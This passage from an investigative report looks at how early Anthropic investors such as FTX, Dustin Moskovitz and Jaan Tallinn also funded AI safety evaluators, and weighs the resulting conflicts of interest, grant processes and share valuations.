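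### The critics' reading and the small-field defence

Critics say the people who fund, run and check the labs form a closed circle and have known one another for years. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some lab staff. Others, on online forums and in the movement's own discussions, have argued that friendship can bias people more than money. Critics also cited the Karnofsky marriage when METR's independence from Anthropic was disputed in September 2026, as Protos reported in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*.

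The comparison with auditors fits the past better than the present. Karnofsky and Christiano both lived with Anthropic's future chief executive and both later had roles at METR, but neither has one now. Karnofsky had left Open Philanthropy's staff more than two years before critics used his marriage to link Coefficient to Anthropic. The looser social ties that METR describes are current, but METR doesn't name the people involved, so readers cannot judge how close those ties are to any particular evaluation.

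Defenders answer that a small new field will inevitably contain couples and old housemates. Few people worked on AI risk in 2017, many of them lived around San Francisco, and those who knew the subject well enough to judge a grant usually knew the applicants. Open Philanthropy has made a similar argument for its grants to people its staff know. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, the remedy for a conflict depends partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available, so safeguards are weaker in a smaller field.

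The field is still small, but how small depends on who is counted. One METR employee wrote that only two or three of its staff had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. Another participant replied that about half the people on the staff list had been around the AI safety scene for four to eight years. Both could be true, since people can attend the same events and live in the same shared houses for years without holding a job in the field.

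The defence explains why such couples exist, but not why one partner should work on a decision that affects the other, and it gets weaker as organisations grow. METR lists 27 technical staff, including Cotra, and could assign someone else to OpenAI without much trouble. Open Philanthropy had fewer people to choose from in 2017, when two of its technical advisers on AI worked at the lab it was about to fund.

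Publishing every relationship could also deter job candidates. A recruiter for leadership posts in effective altruism wrote that some candidates had turned jobs down partly because they did not want strangers discussing their private lives on the forum. An evaluator could avoid most of this problem by describing the tie without naming anyone. For example, METR could state in a report on OpenAI that a METR staff member is married to a director of the OpenAI Foundation and did not work on the evaluation.

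## FTX's Anthropic shares and the Future Fund's safety grants

Sam Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until it went bankrupt in November 2022. He also controlled Alameda Research, a trading firm, and was one of the best-known donors in effective altruism. In the year or so before the collapse, his companies invested $500 million in Anthropic, while his foundation gave millions for AI safety research, including to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where METR began. This case is unusually well documented because FTX's new managers had to account to a bankruptcy court for what the company owned and whom it had paid, whereas grantmakers can choose whether to disclose a marriage or a friendship.

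### The investment in Anthropic

In 2022 Anthropic announced a $580 million Series B. Bankman-Fried led the round, and the company named five other investors: Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh, Jim McClave, Jaan Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Ellison ran Alameda and Singh was a senior FTX executive, so half of the six named investors came from Bankman-Fried's companies. Tallinn had led the previous round. The Center later became Polaris Ventures, according to the EA Forum. Anthropic, which then had about 40 staff, said the money would help it build large-scale infrastructure for studying the safety of its models.

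The announcement did not give the size of each investment or mention Alameda. The details came out during the bankruptcy in Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024). Clifton Bay was the new name of Alameda Research Ventures, which owned the shares. Its first contract with Anthropic was dated 5 October 2021 and amended in March and April 2022, which explains why some reports place the investment in 2021 and others in 2022. The contract was an "M-SAFE", apparently a variety of SAFE, an agreement in which an investor pays immediately and receives shares when the company next sets a share price. If the whole $500 million counted towards the Series B, Bankman-Fried's companies supplied about 86% of it.

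The investment bought 13.56% of Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Crypto exchange FTX to sell shares in AI startup Anthropic* (2024). This implies the company was worth about $3.7 billion. By February 2024 the stake had shrunk to 7.84% because Anthropic had issued new shares to later investors such as Amazon.

Cryptonewz (2024) reported that the shares carried no voting rights. The sale agreement lists a voting agreement among the contracts that any buyer had to accept, but that doesn't show that these shares had votes. Bankman-Fried therefore probably had no formal say in how Anthropic was run, though he stood to gain or lose a fortune on it. He may still have had informal influence, since a company that raises most of a round from one investor has reason to keep that investor willing to fund the next.

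### The Future Fund's grants

The Future Fund was the FTX Foundation's grant programme for projects meant to benefit the long-term future. It opened in February 2022, a few months after Alameda's first contract with Anthropic, and set aside about $30 million for AI safety. Cornell University received $1.5 million for safety research.

ARC received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation in 2022, the year it started its evaluation team. In its public statement about the grant, ARC did not say how much of it, if any, was for evaluation. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, received at least $6.5 million that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023).

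The $500 million investment in Anthropic was about 17 times the Future Fund's whole budget for AI safety, so Bankman-Fried had far more money in Anthropic than he was spending on research that might have exposed the company's faults. However, most of that research did not involve testing Anthropic's models, and ARC is the only one of the three recipients known to have been setting up an evaluation team for frontier models at the time.

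### Unpaid grants and returned money

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's staff announced the same day that they had resigned, and grants they had promised went unpaid, as the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023) noted in a summary of a Reuters report. One recipient, a PhD student at Cambridge, had to leave his course when the money stopped, according to a copy of press coverage on Longterm Wiki (2023).

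Organisations that had already received their grants might have to pay the money back. US bankruptcy law lets the estate (the bankrupt company's remaining property, run for the benefit of its creditors) recover some payments made in the two years before the filing. It can do so, for example, if the company meant to cheat its creditors, or if it was insolvent and received less than fair value in exchange. Grants are easy to challenge because a grantee gives the donor nothing of equal value. The Future Fund had existed for only nine months, so all its grants fell within the two years.

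The Alignment Research Center (ARC) decided within weeks to return its $1.25 million grant. It wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money "morally (if not legally) belongs to FTX customers or creditors", and set it aside until it was clear how to return it. ARC called the decision easy because it had spent little of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. It thought the moral question was harder for organisations that had spent the money on projects they would not otherwise have started.

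ARC also said it might reconsider if customers and creditors were unexpectedly repaid in full. By early 2024 FTX expected to repay its customers in full, though at November 2022 crypto prices. ARC still returned the grant that year, minus legal and administrative expenses.

In October 2023 the FTX estate asked the court for permission to subpoena CAIS about money it had received between May and September 2022. According to the estate's filing, quoted in PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023), CAIS had refused to provide an accounting voluntarily, despite a phone call and several emails. A subpoena is a demand for information, a step short of suing for the money. Press reports from that week do not include CAIS's reasons, and it isn't clear how the dispute ended.

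Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, had already spent or committed its FTX money when the fraud became public. It ran out of cash in early 2023 and asked its two biggest funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined to fund the repayment. Outside AI, Stanford University promised to return its gifts from FTX companies, which the FTX estate put at about $5.5 million in a lawsuit. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford had used the gifts mostly for pandemic research.

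Anthropic never had to consider a refund of this kind because it had sold shares for the $500 million, and the estate could sell those shares. ARC, whose grant was 400 times smaller, had nothing comparable to offer and returned the money.

### Whose money it was

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. He had used missing customer money to buy property, make political donations and invest in start-ups such as Anthropic, according to Head Topics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake*, a repost of a press report. Bankman-Fried still maintains that FTX had enough assets to avoid bankruptcy, and he cited the Anthropic shares in an appeal to the Supreme Court in September 2026. In answer to this argument, Kaplan compared him to a thief who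 bets his loot in Las Vegas and wins, but still has no right to the money.

Some FTX customers argued in 2024 that FTX had never owned the Anthropic shares, because Bankman-Fried had paid for them with deposits embezzled from customers. FTX's lawyer, Andrew Dietderich, replied that the estate was selling everything to repay customers anyway and had $6.4 billion in cash to cover any group that later proved its claim. The customers dropped their objection in exchange for the right to argue later that the proceeds were theirs. The judge approved the sale without deciding who had owned the shares. He added language on creditors' rights to his order, according to The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic*.

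Disclosure would not have protected the grantees from any of this. If ARC had stated in everything it published that FTX paid part of its costs and owned a large part of Anthropic, readers could have allowed for possible bias, but ARC would still have held $1.25 million of a fraudster's money. Conflict-of-interest policies mostly deal with what a donor might want from an evaluator. They do not usually require anyone to check how the donor got the money, or how long the evaluator could keep working if the donor went bankrupt.

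### The sale of the shares

The estate first tried to sell its Anthropic stake in 2023, but that attempt collapsed in June after months of talks. After the judge's approval it sold about two-thirds of the shares in March 2024, to 24 buyers at $30.0045 each. The agreement lists every buyer and the number of shares each agreed to take, from which the payments follow:

| Buyer, March 2024 | Shares | Approximate price |
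|---|---|---|
| Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor | 16,664,167 | $500 million |
| Jane Street | 3,332,833 | $100 million |
| Funds managed by Fidelity | 1,499,775 | $45 million |
| HOF Capital | 999,850 | $30 million |
| Ford Foundation | 166,641 | $5 million |
| Omidyar Network | 49,992 | $1.5 million |
| Nathan Cummings Foundation | 33,328 | $1 million |
| 17 other buyers | 6,719,305 | $202 million |
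| Total | 29,465,891 | $884 million |

Mubadala alone paid as much as Alameda had originally invested. Anthropic seems to have had some say in who bought the shares. Cryptonewz, citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic would not consider investment from Saudi Arabia, on national security grounds.

The estate sold the remaining shares, roughly 15 million, by June at about the same price, according to The Block's *FTX offloads remaining Anthropic shares as bankruptcy cost surpasses $700 million* (2024). The largest buyer, the venture capital firm G Squared, paid $135 million for 4.5 million shares. Most of the other 20 buyers were venture funds. The two sales raised about $1.34 billion, roughly $840 million more than Alameda had paid.

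The sale broke up one shared funder's stake and created some smaller ties. Some of METR's donors come from Jane Street, which became an Anthropic shareholder in March 2024. They gave their own money rather than the firm's, so the tie is weak, and weaker still if they don't share in the firm's profits. Three charitable investors, the Ford Foundation, Omidyar and Cummings, together bought less than 1% of the shares on offer in March. Ford's director of mission investments signed for its purchase, so the foundation presumably meant it to serve its charitable aims as well as earn money.

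### What the stake would have been worth in 2026

Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market on 19 November 2026. *FTX продала акції Anthropic за $1,34 млрд* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian finance site Minfin, cites a calculation by the crypto news site Decrypt that the estate's old holding would have been worth about $43.3 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17. That is about 32 times what the estate received. At the price of the first trade, $111.50, the holding would have been worth $49.7 billion.

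Head Topics put Anthropic's expected value at the listing at $1.4 trillion and estimated that FTX's 7.84% stake would have been worth $35 billion after dilution. This implies that the stake would have shrunk to 2.5%, because Anthropic issued many more shares between 2024 and 2026. Without dilution, it would have been worth $110 billion.

Decrypt's figure appears to come from a count of shares instead. Dividing $43.28 billion by $97.17 gives about 445 million shares, ten times the 44.5 million that the estate sold, so Anthropic had presumably split each old share into ten. A count of shares already allows for dilution, because issuing new shares reduces an investor's percentage but not the number the investor holds. If Decrypt worked this way, Minfin seems to be mistaken in listing later dilution among the things the calculation leaves out. Minfin is right, though, that restrictions might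 have prevented an early sale, that some of the gain might have gone in tax, and that selling so many shares at once would have pushed down the price.

The estate's managers could not have known in 2024 what Anthropic would be worth two years later, and their job was to raise cash for people who had been locked out of their accounts since 2022. In October 2024, the court approved a plan to distribute between $14.7 billion and $16.5 billion. Most customers were to receive at least 118% of their claims, measured in dollars at November 2022 prices. For many of them, that was far less than their coins were later worth.

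If FTX had survived and Bankman-Fried had given the shares to his foundation, paying out 5% of their $43.3 billion value would have provided about $2.2 billion a year, more than Manifund's 2026 total for all the main AI safety funders. Evaluators would have had one dominant donor, whose wealth depended heavily on a company they were testing.

### Whether the overlap affected an evaluation

The known documents show that Bankman-Fried's money reached both Anthropic and ARC, but they contain no example of an evaluation that changed as a result. ARC's statement deals only with who should have the money. The estate reportedly asked CAIS for records of payments and contracts, and FTX's customers were arguing about who owned the Anthropic shares.

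Bankman-Fried's funding is unlikely to have affected ARC's published evaluations. ARC's evaluation team first publicly described its tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models in March 2023, four months after FTX failed. By then ARC had said it would return the grant, and it could expect no more money from him. He could have influenced ARC's earlier decisions about what to test and how, but he had little reason to interfere with a team that had not yet published anything.

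For a time after the collapse, the FTX estate had financial ties to both a lab and an evaluator. It owned about 8% of Anthropic, and ARC held $1.25 million that it intended to return to the estate. A favourable evaluation might have raised the value of the estate's shares. But the estate had little to bargain with, because it had no grants to offer and ARC had already promised to return the money.

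The collapse may have affected evaluators more by leaving them with fewer large donors. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to ARC of $1.25 million over two years, the same amount that ARC had decided to give up. Open Philanthropy did not link the two amounts, and it had already supported ARC that March. But ARC was now relying more on Open Philanthropy, whose main backer, Moskovitz, had also invested in Anthropic.

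## Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares and the grants to evaluators

Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Jaan Tallinn led the round, which raised $124 million. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic was then worth $461 million and that individual investors, some of them associated with effective altruism, dominated the early rounds.

The main public account of the shares is *Change agents*, a late 2025 Forbes India profile of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tuna said her husband had invested "before it was obvious" that AI labs would make money. In early 2025 the couple moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle, which the profile did not name. Tuna said they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Neither the couple nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI, because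 their $30 million contribution in 2017 was a grant.

For about four years, Moskovitz and Tuna stood to gain personally if Anthropic did well, while Open Philanthropy spent their money on groups that test AI models. Since the transfer, any gain goes to charity, though the couple still help choose which charities. Critics and defenders disagree about how much that remaining interest matters.

### What the stake might be worth

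Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million in mid-November 2025. It later set an upper limit on the holding of 0.8% of the company, Protos reported. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion from investors who valued the company at $965 billion. At that valuation the limit comes to:

0.008 × $965 billion = $7.72 billion

This figure is an upper limit, and Forbes's earlier estimate of $500 million suggests that the couple owns much less. The most recent funding round before mid-November 2025 had valued Anthropic at $183 billion. If Forbes used that valuation, the couple owned about 0.27% of the company. Anthropic then sold new shares in two more rounds, which would have cut their stake to about 0.23%, worth roughly $2.3 billion in May 2026. This is also a rough calculation, because Forbes may have used another valuation or applied a discount.

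The gap between $2.3 billion and $7.7 billion exists because Moskovitz has not published how many shares he gave away.

### Good Ventures Foundation's assets

Good Ventures Foundation reported $10.1 billion of assets in its latest available tax filing, according to Protos. Forbes India put the foundation's assets at about $10 billion and Moskovitz's personal fortune at another $11 billion. Moskovitz and his wife also have money in donor-advised funds.

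Dividing $7.72 billion by $10.1 billion gives 76%, but this doesn't establish that Anthropic shares make up 76% of the foundation. The table below shows the same calculation for several dates, using valuations from KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic* and, for the stock market listing, WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

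| Date | Anthropic's value | 0.8% of that value | As a share of $10.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 5% |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $1.5 billion | 14% |
| Early 2026 | $380 billion | $3.0 billion | 30% |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $7.7 billion | 76% |
| November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $12.0 billion | 119% |

The last row is impossible, since no asset can make up 119% of its owner's total assets. The method divides the shares' value at a current price by total assets from a past year's tax filing. If the foundation's Anthropic shares rose by billions after that year, so did its total assets.

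A better calculation also includes the Anthropic shares in the total. If the $10.1 billion included no Anthropic shares and the other assets kept their value, the total in May 2026 would have been $17.8 billion at the upper limit, and Anthropic would have made up 43% of it. With the $2.3 billion figure, Anthropic would have made up 18%. Either would be a large proportion for a foundation to hold in one company.

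Even those percentages assume that Good Ventures Foundation owns the shares, which its filing does not establish. Protos found that the filing does not name Anthropic, and that it lists hundreds of public stocks by name but groups private equity and venture capital into broad categories. The shares could be in one of those categories, the filing may cover a year that ended before the transfer, or the couple may have used a different nonprofit.

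### What the share offering revealed

Anthropic filed for its listing on 26 October 2026, disclosing some of its owners for the first time. Moskovitz's stake was probably too small to appear. US rules require a prospectus to name anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares, along with directors, senior executives and shareholders selling in the offering. The amended prospectus gives holdings for the seven co-founders, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A Reuters list of key investors, carried by KSL, included Tallinn and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, but not Moskovitz.

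Moskovitz or his foundation could have been among the sellers, but only for a small amount. Existing shareholders planned to sell 24 million shares, according to Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*, a Russian report that relays TechCrunch's calculations. The seven co-founders each planned to sell just over 3.3 million, or at least 23.1 million in total. That left at most 0.9 million shares for everyone else, worth about $67 million at the middle of the proposed price range.

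The filing did reveal one charitable holding, about $260 million of Anthropic shares (at the May valuation) owned by two donor-advised funds, according to *Anthropic otkrio koliko su bogati njegovi osnivači*, an article in Forbes' Bosnian edition. Forbes connects these shares with gifts by the co-founders, and Dario Amodei has the sole right to vote them. The holding is only about a ninth of the $2.3 billion that Moskovitz's stake might have been worth, so the two are probably separate.

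Moskovitz's tie to Anthropic is almost entirely financial, because whoever votes his shares has little power over the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that a single share, owned by a company the co-founders run, carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the board. A 0.8% stake would carry at most about 1% of the general vote.

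### The grants

Open Philanthropy (later Coefficient Giving) recommended grants to several organisations that test models or examine labs' safety measures, both while the couple owned the shares and after they gave them up. The table covers ARC, Redwood Research and Epoch AI, which writes and runs benchmarks. The Epoch figures come from *Funders*, Epoch AI's public list of donations of $70,000 or more that it has received. The March 2022 amount for ARC is one forum member's total for the year minus the November grant.

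| Date | Recipient | Amount | Owner of the Anthropic shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | ARC | about $250,000 | Moskovitz and Tuna |
| June 2022 | Epoch AI | $1,960,000 | Moskovitz and Tuna |
| November 2022 | ARC | $1,250,000 | Moskovitz and Tuna |
| February 2023 | Epoch AI | $188,558 | Moskovitz and Tuna |
| April 2023 | Epoch AI | $6,922,565 | Moskovitz and Tuna |
| April 2024 | Epoch AI | $4,132,488 | Moskovitz and Tuna |
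| March 2025 | Epoch AI | $70,000 | Probably the nonprofit vehicle |
| April 2025 | Epoch AI | $8,500,000 | Nonprofit vehicle |
| November 2025 | Redwood Research | $36,600,000 | Nonprofit vehicle |
| March 2026 | Epoch AI | $2,740,000 | Nonprofit vehicle |
| July 2026 | Epoch AI | $600,000 | Nonprofit vehicle |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | $22,732,096 | Nonprofit vehicle |

These grants total about $86 million. About $15 million dates from when Moskovitz and Tuna owned the shares themselves, and about $71 million came after the transfer, when the couple no longer stood to gain personally from the shares.

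The table does not list all of Coefficient Giving's support for evaluators. Coefficient made more than 200 grants for technical AI safety in 2025 alone, and some may well have gone to other testing groups, such as FAR.AI. A dispute arose in 2026 over whether METR had received any of Coefficient's money.

Epoch depends heavily on Coefficient. Its nine grants from Coefficient total $47.8 million, and the other donations for which it publishes a sum total about $2.2 million, so Coefficient provided about 96% of the combined amount. The October 2026 grant is nearly as large as the previous eight together. Epoch also earns fees from AI companies and other clients but does not publish the amounts, and it describes itself as relying mainly on donors.

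Epoch's work bears directly on Anthropic's reputation because it publishes scores that let readers compare models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It also did a small paid project for Anthropic in 2024. Most of Coefficient's recent funding for Epoch was for general support, but some was for particular purposes, including $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres and $70,000 to improve FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of hard mathematics problems.

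Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient, also relies on the evaluators' results. In his letter for 2025, he cited Epoch's index of AI capabilities and METR's time horizons as reasons for taking fast progress more seriously. Coefficient has reason to want these measurements to be accurate if it uses them to plan its spending.

### Who decides a grant

Once Coefficient's staff have recommended a grant, the payment comes from Good Ventures Foundation, a donor-advised fund or one of Coefficient's affiliated nonprofits.

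MATS trains safety researchers and is not an evaluator, but its *Financial Transparency* is a rare record of which body sent each donation. In 2025 MATS received about $20 million from Coefficient and Good Ventures. Of this, $11.8 million came through National Philanthropic Trust and $3.6 million through Silicon Valley Community Foundation, both of which host donor-advised funds. Good Ventures Foundation itself sent $4.6 million, so a search of only Good Ventures' tax filings would have found less than a quarter of the money.

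Moskovitz and Tuna hold strong positions at both Good Ventures and Coefficient. Tuna chairs Coefficient and, according to TIME in 2025, Good Ventures. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy listed the couple and Berger on both of its main boards, each of which had four members. The fourth member was Elie Hassenfeld, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, at the operating company and Divesh Makan at the research nonprofit. The couple therefore had half the votes on each board, and they also covered Open Philanthropy's operating costs.

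Open Philanthropy lists a director named Divesh Makan, which is also the name of the founder of Iconiq, an investment firm that led Anthropic's $13 billion round in 2025. Open Philanthropy's list does not give the director's occupation, and Business Standard's account of Iconiq does not mention Open Philanthropy. If they are the same person, a director of a major funder of AI safety also runs a firm with a large investment in Anthropic.

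The couple are unlikely to examine most grants. Coefficient's 200-odd technical safety grants in 2025 averaged less than $800,000, and Berger says it changed its approval process for many of them so that staff could move faster. But somebody senior presumably looked at the $22.7 million grant to Epoch. Forbes India reports that Tuna doesn't usually talk to grantees but takes a weekly walk with Berger, during which they discuss everything from strategy to how quickly to give money away.

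Outside donors have not reduced the couple's share of Coefficient's AI funding much. Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free advice* reports that outside donors had given mostly to global health. Moskovitz and Tuna's money therefore probably pays for a larger share of Coefficient's AI grants than of its giving as a whole.

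### Which conflict rules apply

Open Philanthropy's conflict-of-interest rules concern the staff who investigate grants. With the Anthropic shares, the interest belongs to the funders, and the organisation's governance page gave no rule for that. Moskovitz and Tuna could agree to a firewall that leaves decisions on grants to evaluators entirely to others. On the boards of November 2025, this would have left two of the four directors, one of them Berger, whom the couple help to oversee. The staff would still know whose money they were spending and what else the couple had invested in.

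US rules on private foundations normally allow a foundation to support a nonprofit that tests a company in which the foundation owns shares. They do restrict financial dealings between a foundation and its own donors or managers, such as loans and sales of property.

Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, disclosed in a footnote to his letter for 2025 that his wife had joined MATS in December as a research manager. Coefficient and Good Ventures provided about 96% of the cash donations that MATS listed for 2025. They sent all of that money before she arrived, and she is not a MATS executive, but Coefficient's lawyers would still have to consider the next grant because she now works there. Berger did not have to disclose this tie, and he gave more detail about it than anyone has given about the Anthropic shares.

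### Where the shares are now

In September 2026 the Substack author Kevin Bass alleged that Moskovitz's Anthropic equity was helping to fund the organisations that support Anthropic's safety evaluator. Protos reported the allegation without checking it and quoted Moskovitz as saying, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." Berger wrote that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient.

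The two statements are consistent if Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, owns the shares and Coefficient only advises it. Berger's point is correct but narrow, because if the foundation sells the shares, Coefficient's staff will probably recommend how to spend much of the proceeds.

One commenter answered Berger by pointing to Karnofsky's marriage, but Karnofsky was on neither of the boards that Open Philanthropy listed in November 2025. Tuna, who chairs both the adviser and the foundation, would have been a stronger example.

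Bass's claim that the equity pays for grants is harder to judge. The shares can't pay for anything directly until they are sold, and in the statements Protos reported, neither Moskovitz nor Berger said whether the foundation had sold any. Its main chances to sell before the listing were probably two organised sales, of $157 million in June 2025 and $4.7 billion in April 2026. According to Forbes, investors took part in both alongside executives and employees.

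Unsold shares can still affect a private foundation's spending, because US law requires it to pay out roughly 5% of its investment assets each year. At the upper limit of $7.7 billion, the Anthropic shares would add about $386 million a year to the required payout, more than four times the $86 million in grants to Epoch, ARC and Redwood over almost five years. The foundation could meet the requirement by selling other assets, and it could spend the money on causes other than AI, such as malaria nets. If the shares are in a donor-advised fund instead, US law sets no minimum payout.

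It therefore matters which vehicle holds the stake, and Moskovitz's phrase "our foundation" is the closest thing to an answer. He and Tuna have disclosed that the stake exists, when they transferred it and why. The number of shares, any sales and any voting agreement are not public. Under Coefficient's rule of October 2026, it and Good Ventures give equity in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, but it isn't clear whether the rule covers shares that Moskovitz bought himself in 2021. If the couple applied it to the Anthropic stake, a rise in the company's value would no longer add to the budget from which they fund evaluators.

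## Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and other investors who fund AI safety research

At least four of the five investors that Anthropic (2021) named when it announced its $124 million Series A also fund work on AI safety: Moskovitz; Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit since renamed Macroscopic Ventures. Tallinn and the Center bought more shares in the Series B a year later. Anthropic did not say in either announcement how much each of them invested.

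### Tallinn's investments in AI companies

Tallinn made his fortune from the sale of Skype in 2009. He was sceptical of warnings that advanced AI could wipe out humanity until March of that year, when he spent four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of this risk. He went on to invest more than $100 million in over 100 start-ups, hoping to steer AI towards safety, according to Semafor's 2023 interview *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*.

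Tallinn was an early investor and board member at DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. Fortune (2020) called him an early backer of OpenAI, but Semafor reports that he offered to pay for its safety research, met Dario Amodei and others there regularly, and in the end put no money in. Semafor's version is probably right, because it is more detailed and draws on an interview with him. Tallinn has also given money to companies without asking for shares. In 2020, for example, he made a gift to a technology company in which he had already invested.

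When Tallinn heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company, he contacted him immediately, and he went on to lead Anthropic's first funding round. He told Semafor that he had mixed feelings, because a lab focused on safety was a good thing, but a new competitor could also make everyone go faster, which he called "proliferation".

Tallinn argued for Luke Muehlhauser to join Anthropic's board, rather than taking a seat himself, calling him "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about". Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy, became a director and served until 2024. During those years he helped govern a lab while employed by the largest funder of AI safety, much as Karnofsky had at OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy was recommending grants to groups such as ARC and Epoch AI.

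### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses grants

Most of Tallinn's published giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). It organised about $152 million in gifts and grants from 2019 to 2025, according to a copy of its home page on Longterm Wiki. An EA Forum post, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, classified the 89 organisations that SFF recommended in 2025 and found that 86% of the money went to AI.

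The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a panel of "recommenders" assess applications instead of having programme officers pick grantees. An applicant first needs a "speculation grant", an early payment that also secures a place in the main round. According to SFF, Tallinn or one of its advisers chooses the people who approve these grants, and over 95% of applications in past rounds had a speculation grant. For each group, a recommender then estimates how much good the next dollar would do, and how quickly that benefit falls as the group receives more money.

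Suppose a recommender thinks a dollar is worth 10 points to one evaluator and 6 to another, and that each figure falls by one point for every $100,000 that evaluator receives. Of $600,000, the first $400,000 goes to the first evaluator, at which point a dollar is worth 6 points to either. They split the remaining $200,000 equally, so the first ends up with $500,000 and the second with $100,000.

Tallinn makes similar estimates about the recommenders, setting how much of his money should be allocated according to each one's judgement. Software combines all the estimates, and he can then adjust the final amounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names nine of that year's twelve recommenders, and the other three asked to remain anonymous. The round recommended $34.33 million, well above the $10 million to $20 million SFF had expected.

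Recommenders come from the same small field as the applicants. Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who run MIRI, both served as recommenders in 2025, and MIRI received $1.6 million in that round. Only $46,000 of that came from the six-person track they sat on, and the rest came from a separate track on AI and freedom. This split is consistent with the two men staying out of the decision on MIRI, although the other track's recommenders may simply have rated it more highly. Three recommenders were anonymous, so outsiders can't make even this rough check on them.

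The method does not address Tallinn's own shares. He helps to choose who approves the early payments, decides how far to trust each recommender and has the final say on amounts. He could punish an evaluator for a harsh report on Anthropic, though the recommenders would be well placed to notice. Other people's judgement plays a part in his grants, but the process does not fully separate them from his investments.

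### What SFF has given to evaluators

Tallinn was a larger donor than Open Philanthropy to ARC, the organisation where METR began. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's table of recommended grants lists $2,179,000 of his money for ARC as a whole in the second half of 2022, and $3,247,000 for ARC's evaluation team alone in the first half of 2023. Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for ARC in 2022.

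ARC's team published its first account of testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in March 2023. Jaan Tallinn, the lead investor in Anthropic's first round, was also the main known donor to the team. His donations were for general support, and there is no evidence that he tried to influence the tests.

The amounts below cover all of SFF's rounds from 2022 to 2026. They include pledges that Tallinn pays only if other donors give too.

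| Organisation | From Tallinn | From Moskovitz (2026 only) |
|---|---|---|
| METR, including ARC's evaluation team | $6,200,000 | none |
| FAR.AI | $5,485,000 | $771,000 |
| Palisade Research | $2,571,000 | $1,360,000 |
| Redwood Research | $2,372,000 | none |
| SecureBio | $1,587,000 | $896,000 |
| Apollo Research | $903,000 | $306,000 |
| Epoch AI | $704,000 | $542,000 |
| Total | $19,822,000 | $3,875,000 |

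Not all of this money paid for model testing. SecureBio, for example, works on preventing pandemics in general. The total from Tallinn may be higher, since he has said that about half of his philanthropy does not appear in SFF's list.

About $3.8 million of Tallinn's total is in matching pledges, which SFF introduced in 2025 to bring in other donors and make its grantees more independent. METR's 2026 award was $775,000 outright and up to $1,426,000 in matching money, so METR could collect most of it only by finding other supporters. Matching is a sensible way to reduce an evaluator's dependence on one investor, though it also lets that investor influence where other people's donations go.

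Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder in the SFF round in 2026. That year he provided about 84% of the money for the five organisations in the table that received grants from both men. Moskovitz and Tallinn, who were among the first investors in Anthropic, were now funding the same evaluators through the same process, although METR's 2026 grant came from Tallinn alone.

SFF can also fund companies, and it decides case by case whether to make a grant or an investment. Apollo Research received its 2026 award as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. SFF lists the award as general support without saying whether Tallinn or Moskovitz received shares in return. If either did, he would own part of both a lab and a company that tests labs.

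Tallinn also gave $1,017,000 in the 2026 round to PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, and $371,000 a year earlier to AI Lab Watch, which tracked how well the labs handled safety. If PauseAI succeeded, it would probably destroy much of the value of his Anthropic shares. His grant to it is therefore fairly good evidence that he doesn't choose grants to protect those shares, although a campaign with little chance of success poses only a small risk to them.

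### Eric Schmidt and Schmidt Sciences

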